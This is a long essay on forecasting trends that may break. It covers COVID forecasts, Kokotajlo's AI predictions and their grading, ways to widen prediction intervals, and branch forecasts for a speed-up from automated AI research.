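The CDC kept publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, and its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) warned readers not to rely on them for decisions about whether or when trends might change rapidly. The warning explained what the forecasts couldn't do and why, but readers still had to guess how likely a rapid change was.

Many forecasts were conditional without being labelled as such, which was part of the trouble. Cramer and colleagues report that the Hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts that allowed for every way the epidemic might change, but most models relied on explicit or implicit assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

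The coverage formula gives a rough estimate of how much this could explain. If 95% intervals covered 95% of outcomes when there was no break and always missed after one, 80% coverage would mean that breaks affected about 16% of the forecasts. The 50% intervals should then have covered about 42% of outcomes. But Lopez and colleagues found that no team's 50% intervals for cases covered more than 36% at any geographical scale. The comparison is loose, because the 80% figure comes from the ensemble at longer horizons and an earlier period. Still, it suggests that the teams were overconfident even about weeks without a break, and that labelling the forecasts as conditional would have solved only part of the problem.

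### Kokotajlo's essay about 2026

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model. The essay is a useful case because he stopped the forecast at a regime change he could see coming.

Daniel Kokotajlo had meant his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, to continue to human-level AI and beyond. He wrote in the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 follow-up, that he had "chickened out". He explained this more fully in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When his draft reached 2027, AI had begun to automate AI research, and he found the results so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

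The essay promised a sequel, which took almost four years to appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* attributes at least some of the delay to Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, which hired him about a year after the essay. While he worked there, he was limited in how much he could speculate in public. Readers waiting for the sequel couldn't tell whether he had nothing useful to say about 2027 or wasn't free to speak.

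How good was the part he published? *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Claims graded | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All years | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row is the sum of the yearly figures. The post's own total row also gives 35 claims, but lists only 8 as partly right and 6 as wrong.

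The share of claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Accuracy seems to have decayed gradually, although there are few claims and the later ones may have been harder. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and every wrong claim scored at least 3. The most impressive claims included predictions that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs within about a year.

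The grading was informal, taking about an hour and relying mostly on intuition, though the grader revised several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. The essay gave a single story without probabilities, so nobody can use it to judge Kokotajlo's calibration. Nobody graded a reference forecast either, such as what a well-informed but less imaginative researcher would have written in 2021, so we can't tell when, if ever, the essay stopped being better than that.

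Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He thought it had correctly described the progression from text-prediction models to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to agents. He had also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. He said that getting the exact years right was partly luck.

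His clearest misses were about society and industry. He had expected far more AI propaganda, with political groups retreating to separate versions of the internet, and had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories. He had also thought that developers would train agents largely on games, and hadn't worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process video. He underestimated some things too. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, but told Collier that the number was already in the billions.

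This is a strong record for an essay written in 2021, but it is weaker evidence for his later forecasts because Kokotajlo deleted the chapter he trusted least, so nobody could grade it. In a reply to Thane (2025), he said that the essay had forecast fairly ordinary trends in AI capabilities, whereas *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then forecasts an intelligence explosion, which is inherently harder to predict. Success at forecasting ordinary trends is some evidence of skill at forecasting an intelligence explosion, but probably not much.

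The deleted chapter's date, at least, would have been a useful forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI would begin to drive its own development in about 2027. Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast, with five more years of evidence, puts a superhuman AI researcher in the same year. Kokotajlo could have given readers that date and a rough probability without describing what happened next.

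### What readers make of silence

One objection to truncation is that readers will fill the gap themselves. A hospital manager who has to plan staffing four weeks ahead but receives a one-week forecast may carry the last figure forward. Someone who reads Kokotajlo's story, which ends in 2026 with helpful AI assistants, may imagine 2027 as more of the same. Both have assumed that little will change, which is itself a forecast, and one the forecaster may consider unlikely. Kokotajlo, for example, stopped at 2026 because he thought a great deal would happen next.

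A forecaster who stops at the limit can state where the model stops being informative and how likely the trend is to break. For task length, the forecaster might end the published figures in December 2027, give a 60% chance of automated AI research before 2029, and admit having little idea how quickly task length would grow after that. It would be hard to mistake this forecast for a prediction that little will change in 2029.

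*AI 2027* does part of this while continuing the story. In the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, it explains in a box at the end of 2026 that the forecast up to that point relies heavily on extrapolating straight lines. After that, trends become much less predictable because AI begins to speed up AI research, and progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. *AI 2027* does not say there how likely progress is to fall outside that range.

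The reply seems right, but it only works if the warning stays attached to the forecast. People who copy a chart into a presentation may well leave out the note, so printing the probability on the chart itself would help.

Stopping the forecast at the limit also commits the forecaster to saying something about the period after it. Someone who feels they can't predict task length in 2029 must still estimate the chance that the regime will have changed by then. This is easier because it requires one probability instead of a distribution over values that could differ by a factor of 10,000. But if that probability is 60%, a forecast that assumes no change covers only the less likely case, and people planning for 2029 will still need some guidance on the more likely one.

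## Widening the intervals

Instead of stopping in 2027, a forecaster could continue to 2029 with wider intervals. The difficulty is deciding how wide to make them.

The log score gives some guidance. Suppose the correct forecast is a normal distribution, and a forecaster gets its centre right but states a standard deviation *s* times the correct one. The average loss in score is then

ln *s* + 1/(2*s*²) − ½

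A standard deviation twice the correct size incurs a penalty of 0.32, while one that is half the correct size incurs a penalty of 0.81. For an error of a factor of three, the penalties are 0.65 and 2.90. A forecaster who is unsure about the width should therefore lean towards a wider interval, although unnecessary width always incurs some penalty.

### How errors grow along a trend

Many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*, the "yearly deviation". The shocks are permanent, so an upward shock in one year raises the expected cost in every later year.

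A forecast *h* years ahead has two sources of error. The first is the sum of the shocks still to come, which has variance *hK*². The second is that the forecaster has to estimate μ from the last *m* yearly changes. The average of those changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies its error by *h*, which adds *h*²*K*²/*m*. The two errors come from different years, so their variances add up:

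error variance = *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The square root gives the standard error, here in yearly deviations:

| Years ahead | Trend known exactly | Trend estimated from 16 changes | Trend estimated from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

With only five yearly changes to estimate the trend from, a forecaster who ignores uncertainty about the trend will make a 20-year interval less than half as wide as it should be. Trend uncertainty and future shocks contribute equally to forecast error when the horizon, *h*, equals the number of yearly changes, *m*. At longer horizons, trend uncertainty contributes more.

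Because the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same few changes, the interval should use a Student *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 estimated standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Someone who ignored both problems would draw a 20-year interval of 8.8 yearly deviations either way, when it should be about 28. The narrower interval would contain the outcome about 57% of the time, even if the trend never changed.

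Farmer and Lafond tested this on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. At each past date, they fitted the trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlapped, so they simulated cost records with the same overlaps to see how much variation to expect by chance.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. With the strength of this effect set at 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. This change raises the standard error of the 20-year forecast from 10 to roughly 13 times the yearly standard deviation.

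The match is less impressive than it sounds because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit those same errors. Estimates from the cost records themselves averaged about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. Changes in the underlying trends may account for some of the difference. Farmer and Lafond also made the test easier by dropping the 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies those would be.

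Even so, one simple model gave roughly the right widths for very different technologies. The records included several clear breaks in trend, so the widths already allow for breaks of that size and frequency.

The intervals can be very wide. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when the price was 82 cents per watt. Their method gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% interval from about 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

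METR's record of task length holds about seven yearly changes, so the basic formula gives a three-year forecast a standard error of about 2.1 yearly deviations. But if a new regime began in late 2025, only one of those changes belongs to it. The standard error then rises to about 3.5 yearly deviations, and nobody can estimate the size of a yearly deviation from a single change. Discarding the older data also makes forecasts less accurate if the regime has not changed. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the fitted record to 16 years.

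### Setting the width from past errors

A forecaster with a long record can measure past errors instead of using the formula. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published long-range projections since the early 1980s. Each edition contains a reference case and several scenarios with different assumptions, such as higher oil prices or slower economic growth.

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared the outcomes for 18 quantities with the range between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios. The range contained the outcome only 14% of the time in projections published between 2003 and 2014 for two to nine years ahead. The EIA doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios and usually changes only one or a few assumptions at a time, so it never claimed the range would contain a particular share of outcomes. But it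 has presented the scenarios as its way of addressing uncertainty, and many readers probably took them for the plausible range.

A forecaster can build a better interval for a ten-year projection by collecting the errors of all earlier ten-year projections, calculating their standard deviation, and centering a normal distribution with that standard deviation on the new projection. For natural gas prices, the standard deviation at ten years is 0.794 on a logarithmic scale, so a 90% interval runs from about a quarter of the projected price to nearly four times it. For electricity sales, the standard deviation is only 8%, so the interval extends roughly 13% above and below the projection.

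Kaack and colleagues compared four versions of this idea, using the earlier projections to set the widths and the later ones to test them. Their score penalised both misses and unnecessary width. The normal distribution based on past errors scored best for 9 of the 18 quantities and significantly better than the scenarios for all 18. However, they published no coverage figures for the new intervals, so we know these improved on the 14% ranges but not whether a 90% interval would have covered 90% of outcomes.

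Another version needs no record of past forecasts, so it is useful to anyone forecasting something for the first time. It sets the width to the typical change across all pairs of historical values *h* years apart. This version came first for three quantities and second for eight. For a three-year forecast of task length, though, METR's record has only about two pairs that don't overlap.

Wider intervals didn't make the central projections more informative. Repeating the latest value beat the EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities, and correcting the reference case for its past bias made it worse for all but two quantities. A forecaster can therefore correct the width of the intervals and still be forecasting past the content horizon.

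The error record also contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 editions of the projections, but consecutive ten-year projections share nine of their ten years, so their errors tend to be similar. The team tried giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant to current conditions, but this helped in only some cases.

A more recent master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic 2026), supports the general approach but not the normal distribution. It applied the same four versions to the EIA's monthly forecasts from 2004 to 2024, which reach up to two years ahead. Intervals based on the actual distribution of past errors generally did better than those based on a normal distribution, which understated the chance of extreme price spikes. Monthly forecasts provide many more past errors to work from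 than yearly ones, so the shape of the tails is easier to see. Where the record is short, a normal distribution may still be safer because it extends beyond the worst error so far.

### Allowing for errors nobody suspected

Forecasters with no record of past errors have to rely on their own estimates of uncertainty. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) examined how overconfident such estimates had been in measurements of physical quantities, national population projections and US energy projections. Large errors were so common that Shlyakhter described their probabilities with an exponential distribution, whose tails shrink much more slowly than a normal distribution's.

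*Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* attributes these tails to variation from case to case in the ratio of the true standard deviation to the stated one. The errors are normal if the ratio is always 1, but their tails become exponential if it varies enough.

Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, but the stated standard deviation is correct half the time and a third of the true value the other half. The nominal 95% intervals then have about 72% coverage. Errors of more than five stated standard deviations occur nearly 5% of the time, compared with about one time in 1.7 million if the stated value were always correct. The forecaster would need intervals 2.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

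Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, found the same problem in forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. Normal distributions gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. Triangular distributions did worse, because they give no probability to anything outside their end points. Shlyakhter recommended multiplying stated ranges by a default safety factor based on the errors of similar past forecasts.

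Normal distributions still performed well in Kaack and colleagues' test, probably in part because their widths came from actual errors, which already included many earlier surprises. A safety factor is most useful when applied to someone's own estimate of the uncertainty.

Asking experts does not necessarily produce better ranges. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those that two simple models would have made in past years. Moore's law relates cost to time, and Wright's law relates it to cumulative deployment. The models' ranges did better at capturing the costs observed in 2019, and their medians were closer to those costs. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

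All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would still be risky, because Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts tended to overestimate progress slightly. The six technologies also provide less evidence than six independent cases would. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article about the study by the research centre CMCC, includes the researchers' warning that they covered a particular period and correlated technologies.

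A forecaster also can't rely on the two models to correct each other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the models' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Similar answers from both models are therefore only weak evidence that the interval is wide enough.

The choice of model adds another kind of uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning* examines the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water. Costs may fall as total worldwide production grows, or the cost of each design or in each region may depend on its own production. These assumptions can give materially different projections even with the same learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall when production doubles. An interval that allows only for uncertainty about the learning rate leaves out uncertainty about which assumption is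 right.

Experts may be more useful if they answer a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. They then used past technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging, but the result covers only three technologies, and very wide ranges would also overlap actual costs.

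### Adjusting the width after each miss

A forecaster who makes many forecasts and soon sees the results can adapt the intervals to the errors. Conformal prediction turns almost any model's output into intervals. In a simple version, the forecaster collects the model's recent errors, finds the size that 90% of them stay below, and extends the interval that far on either side of each new forecast. This gives about 90% coverage if the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors, a condition that a regime change breaks.

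Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the cut-off move. Let α be the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and α*ₜ* the share that the forecaster currently uses to pick the cut-off. After each outcome,

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − miss*ₜ*)

where miss*ₜ* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. At that setting, each miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while each success raises it by 0.0005 and narrows the next interval. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses.

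They tested it on daily stock volatility, aiming for 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply with a fixed cut-off but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive one. They featured four stocks for which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. It also kept coverage near 90% in a reconstruction of the 2020 US election night, when the mix of counties reporting changed from one time zone to the next.

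These results are less reassuring about sudden breaks than they seem. Gibbs and Candès measured coverage of stock volatility over windows of 500 trading days, so two weeks in which every interval missed would lower a window's average by only about two percentage points.

The mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. It makes no assumptions about how the data arise, but it applies only to the average over a long run. After *T* forecasts, with γ at 0.005 and a 10% target, the share of misses can differ from 10% by at most 181/*T*. That limit falls to ten percentage points only after 1,810 forecasts. Gibbs and Candès note that their long-run result provides no information about coverage at a single time step. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage in the long run by giving infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and one too narrow to contain the outcome the tenth time.

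Suppose a break makes all new errors larger than any in the past record, and the forecaster doesn't add the new errors to that record. Starting from 0.1, α*ₜ* takes 23 misses in a row to fall below zero, which makes the interval infinitely wide. That is about a month of daily forecasts or more than five months of weekly ones. With a step size of 0.1 it takes only two misses, but then a few chance misses in ordinary conditions can also produce infinite intervals. A long calm period before the break leaves the intervals narrower than usual when it arrives, because 100 successes in a row at the smaller step size raise α*ₜ* from 0.10 to 0.15.

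Gibbs and Candès left open how to choose the step size without knowing how quickly conditions will change, and how to handle outcomes that arrive late. They continued the work in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites several other extensions published between 2022 and 2024. It describes the original guarantee, coverage on average over the stream of data, as weaker than the guarantees available when the data change less drastically.

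Better rules for choosing the step size could shorten the run of misses, but no method that adjusts only to past misses can widen the interval before the first one. With a three-year forecast of task length, a forecaster would discover that first miss three years after publication. The forecaster could check one-month forecasts sooner and use their misses as a warning, but would then have to guess how much to widen the three-year interval.

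### What a single interval cannot cover

Wider intervals work best when the process drifts gradually and the forecaster has many similar cases to learn from. Technology costs often meet both conditions. Their trends have also had breaks, but Farmer and Lafond could measure how much those breaks added to forecast errors.

Forecasters can't infer from a record without a break how wide the interval should be, or that breaks are rare. At a hazard rate of 26% a year, about 5% of ten-year periods would pass without a break. Someone forecasting automated AI research has to estimate both the hazard rate and the size of the effect from evidence other than past errors in the trend.

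For example, suppose annual growth in task length typically differs from its average by one doubling. With seven yearly changes in the record, the basic formula gives a 90% interval for three years ahead that runs from about one-sixteenth of the trend value to 16 times it. That is much wider than the fivefold total range from uncertainty about the doubling time alone. Yet the forecast still puts the probability of a task length at least 100 times the trend value, about where the earlier example of a speed-up would end, at slightly less than 1%. That interval is too narrow for a forecaster who thinks automated AI research has a 60% chance of arriving before 2029 and could well cause such a speed-up.

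If the likely outcomes are a large speed-up or a stall, they fall into two separate clusters, and a single normal distribution puts most of its probability between them. Even if the forecaster widened the interval to 100-fold either way, 68% of the probability would still lie within a factor of 16 of the old trend, where few outcomes would fall.

Coal prices show something similar on a smaller scale. The EIA overestimated them for many years and then underestimated them, so at many horizons the errors formed two humps. Kaack and colleagues got better scores from a distribution that kept the shape of the past errors than from a normal one, which was possible because the record contained both humps. If the record contains only one, a forecaster has to add the other by judgement, and readers can see and dispute that judgement more easily in separate branches than in a very wide interval.

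## Adding branches for a change of regime

To add branches for the old trend and a large speed-up, a forecaster needs an event that separates the two cases, a probability for that event, and a forecast for each case.

The event, or trigger, should be something people can observe and agree on. "AI begins to accelerate AI research" is a poor trigger because people could argue for years about whether it had happened. "By the end of 2028, METR publishes an estimate that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at a leading AI company" is better because it sets a date, a threshold and a judge.

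The trigger also shouldn't depend on the quantity being forecast. If a break means that task length grew more than 1,000-fold, the forecast of fast growth after a break is true by definition, and nobody learns of the break until the forecast is due. Statistical tests of the trend have a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI compared its fitted curves on six months of later data, so a forecaster who used that test as the trigger would probably detect a break many months late.

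The probability of a break by a given date follows from the hazard rate. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of getting through a short period *d* without a break is about 1 − *hd*. Multiplying these chances over *t* years gives e^(−*ht*), so

P(break by *t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

With *h* = 0.1, the probability is 9.5% after one year, 26% after three and 63% after ten. The formula also converts a probability for one date into a probability for another. If a forecaster gives automated AI research a 60% chance before 2029, about two years away, the implied hazard rate is 0.46 a year. If that rate continues, the probability by late 2029 is about 75%.

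If the hazard rate changes over time, one adds up the yearly rates. Rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in successive years add up to 0.9, which gives a 59% chance of a break within three years. If the break may already have happened, with probability *p*₀, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₀)e^(−*ht*). This version may suit AI better, given METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace.

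The forecast for the break case has to allow for different break dates. In the earlier example, automated research doubled the pace of growth after one year, which made task length after three years about 100 times the old trend value. If the break came after two and a half years, task length would be only about three times the trend value. A forecaster can use the hazard rate to simulate many break dates and collect the resulting forecasts.

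Finally, let *f*₀ be the forecast distribution without a break, *f*₁ the distribution with one, and *p* the probability of a break by the forecast date. The combined forecast is the mixture

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *p*)*f*₀(*x*) + *p* *f*₁(*x*)

### Branches compared with one wide curve

Suppose a forecaster measures three years of progress in powers of ten, so that 1 means tenfold growth. Without a break, the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 (about 32-fold) and standard deviation 0.3. With a break, the mean is 4 (10,000-fold) and the standard deviation is 1. The probability of a break is 25%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of just under 0.1 a year.

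The alternative is to widen the interval, using one normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixture. The mean is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.125. The variance has a part from the spread within each branch and a part from the distance between them:

variance = (1 − *p*)σ₀² + *p*σ₁² + *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The total variance here is 0.0675 + 0.25 + 1.172 = 1.489, so the standard deviation is 1.22. About 79% of the variance comes from the distance between the branches.

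The last column of this table gives the average log score if the branches and the 25% are correct:

| Forecast | Score if outcome is 1.5 | Score if outcome is 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches | 0.0 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| One wide curve | −1.25 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| No-break forecast alone | 0.3 | −34 | −10 |

The wide curve does as well as the branches if the break happens, but loses 1.25 if it doesn't, because it spreads probability over values that are unlikely in either case. It gives a 19% chance of growth between about 160-fold and 630-fold, while the branches together give less than 3%. It also gives a 4% chance that the quantity will shrink over the three years, which is very unlikely under either branch.

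The no-break forecast gains only 0.3 over the branches when it is right, and loses about 32 when the outcome is 4. The exact size of that loss depends on how fast the tails of a normal distribution shrink, but a forecast with fatter tails would still lose heavily.

What if the 25% is wrong? If the true probability is π and the forecaster states *p*, the average loss is at most

π ln(π/*p*) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − *p*))

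and very close to this when the branches barely overlap, as here. The next table shows the loss from stating 25%, along with the branches' remaining lead over the wide curve, which was also built on the 25%:

| True probability of a break | Loss from stating 25% | Lead over the wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.18 |

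The forecast with branches still scores better even if the true probability is 95%, because the two forecasts score about the same after a break. So in this example, a rough estimate of the probability is enough to make branches worthwhile.

A missing branch lowers the score more. Suppose progress stalls and the outcome is 0.5, or about threefold growth. The branches then score −5.5 and the wide curve −2.0. If the forecaster had moved 5% of the probability from the no-break case to a third branch centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the branches would have scored −2.7. The extra branch would lower the score by only 0.07 if the old trend continued. So it seems sensible to include any kind of break that the forecaster can describe and wouldn't dismiss, even at a low probability.

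### Where the probability can come from

One source is the history of other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five, so the jump is 95 years.

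The researchers found 14 jumps of at least a century's progress that also departed clearly from the earlier trend. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which implies a 0.3% chance of a jump in a given trend over three years. Because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

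The rate of large jumps depends heavily on how one counts them. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.0002 a year, largely because some trends cover thousands of years with few data. But 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. If a trend gets five new data points a year, the chance of at least one such jump in three years is 19%, far higher than the yearly rate implies.

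The definition of a jump also fits AI badly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a century of progress would multiply task length by about 10^100. The hundredfold speed-up in the earlier example equals only two extra years of progress, too few to count even as a "moderate" discontinuity, which starts at ten years. The low rate of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence against a speed-up of this kind.

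Changes in the rate of growth are more relevant. For example, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvins a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvins a year after it.

Some jumps were also easier to foresee than a constant hazard rate implies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the first intercontinental missile, which in 1957 greatly increased how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across at all. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted a large jump once rockets had the range. AI research may have a similar threshold, if gradual improvements have little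 effect until AI systems can do nearly all the work. A forecaster who believes this should give the years near the threshold a higher hazard rate.

For an event that has never happened, forecasters can base a starting estimate on the number of failures so far. Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. Before the first trial this is 50%, which is far too high for most ambitious projects. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a more flexible set of rules to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The inputs include the chance of success on the first trial and the date when the trials began.

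In a simple version, if the first trial has a 1/*k* chance of success, the next one after *n* failures has a 1/(*k* + *n*) chance. If each year from 1956, when AI research became a named field, counts as one trial, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is then about 9% if *k* is 100 and 1.5% if *k* is 1,000. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. At a constant hazard rate, 8% over 16 years is about 1.6% over three years.

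The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Epoch AI's explanation of the method describes a version that counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far as a trial. A year in which the total grows by 10% then contains about ten trials, and a year of 30% growth contains about 26. The hazard rate therefore rises when the field expands quickly, which seems more realistic than giving every calendar year the same chance.

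Davidson's method deliberately leaves out most evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. The method was a reasonable starting point in 2021, but a forecaster who can now see systems finishing a week's work has much better evidence than the number of years without success. It also forecasts AGI rather than automated AI research, which could come earlier.

Experts can take that newer evidence into account, but they have often underestimated AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI specialists, economists and "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one of these surveys. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end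 of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median also hid a good deal of disagreement, since the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on short-term questions was only limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates deserve more weight.

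These sources can give very different answers for similar periods: 0.3% from historical jumps, 1.6% from Davidson's central estimate, and 60% from the forecaster who expects automated research before 2029. They measure different events, so averaging them would make little sense. For AI, current evidence about automated research deserves most of the weight. The historical rates mainly show that large breaks are rare in most trends.

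### Conditional forecasts about AI

Economists have already tried forecasting with branches. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy under each one and overall.

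| Economists' forecasts | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall | – | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities also gives 2.5%, so the economists were consistent as a group, though less so individually. Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to each economist's overall and rapid forecasts, then worked out what these implied for the other scenarios. Depending on the question, 11–21% of the results were impossible.

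The variance formula shows how this can happen. Suppose someone's overall forecast has a standard deviation of 1, but they give a 20% probability to a rapid scenario in which their forecast has a standard deviation of 3. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to the variance, which is more than the overall variance of 1. Some of the impossible results may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs. Still, anyone who asks for both kinds of forecast should check that they agree, or calculate the overall forecast from the branches.

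Economists were more optimistic under the rapid scenario, but also less certain. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts for GDP growth was 1.98 percentage points in that scenario and 1.36 in the other two combined. But only about 5% of the total variance came from the difference between the rapid scenario and the others, compared with 79% from the distance between the branches in the three-year example above.

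Branches add little to this GDP forecast, since a single curve would cover most of the same outcomes. Many of the economists thought businesses would take years to adopt even very capable AI. A forecast of AI capabilities should benefit more from branches, because automated research would affect capabilities directly.

The economists' estimates are less useful as a probability that AI research will be automated, because the scenarios combined research, office work and robotics, and respondents could choose "rapid" with different technologies in mind. The survey also showed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. A panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

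In a smaller study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters directly about a speed-up in AI progress. The question was whether, in any two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

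The median AI forecaster gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the researchers asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarises this as forecasters' estimates rising to 18%, but 18% was the superforecasters' median, and the AI forecasters' median hardly changed.

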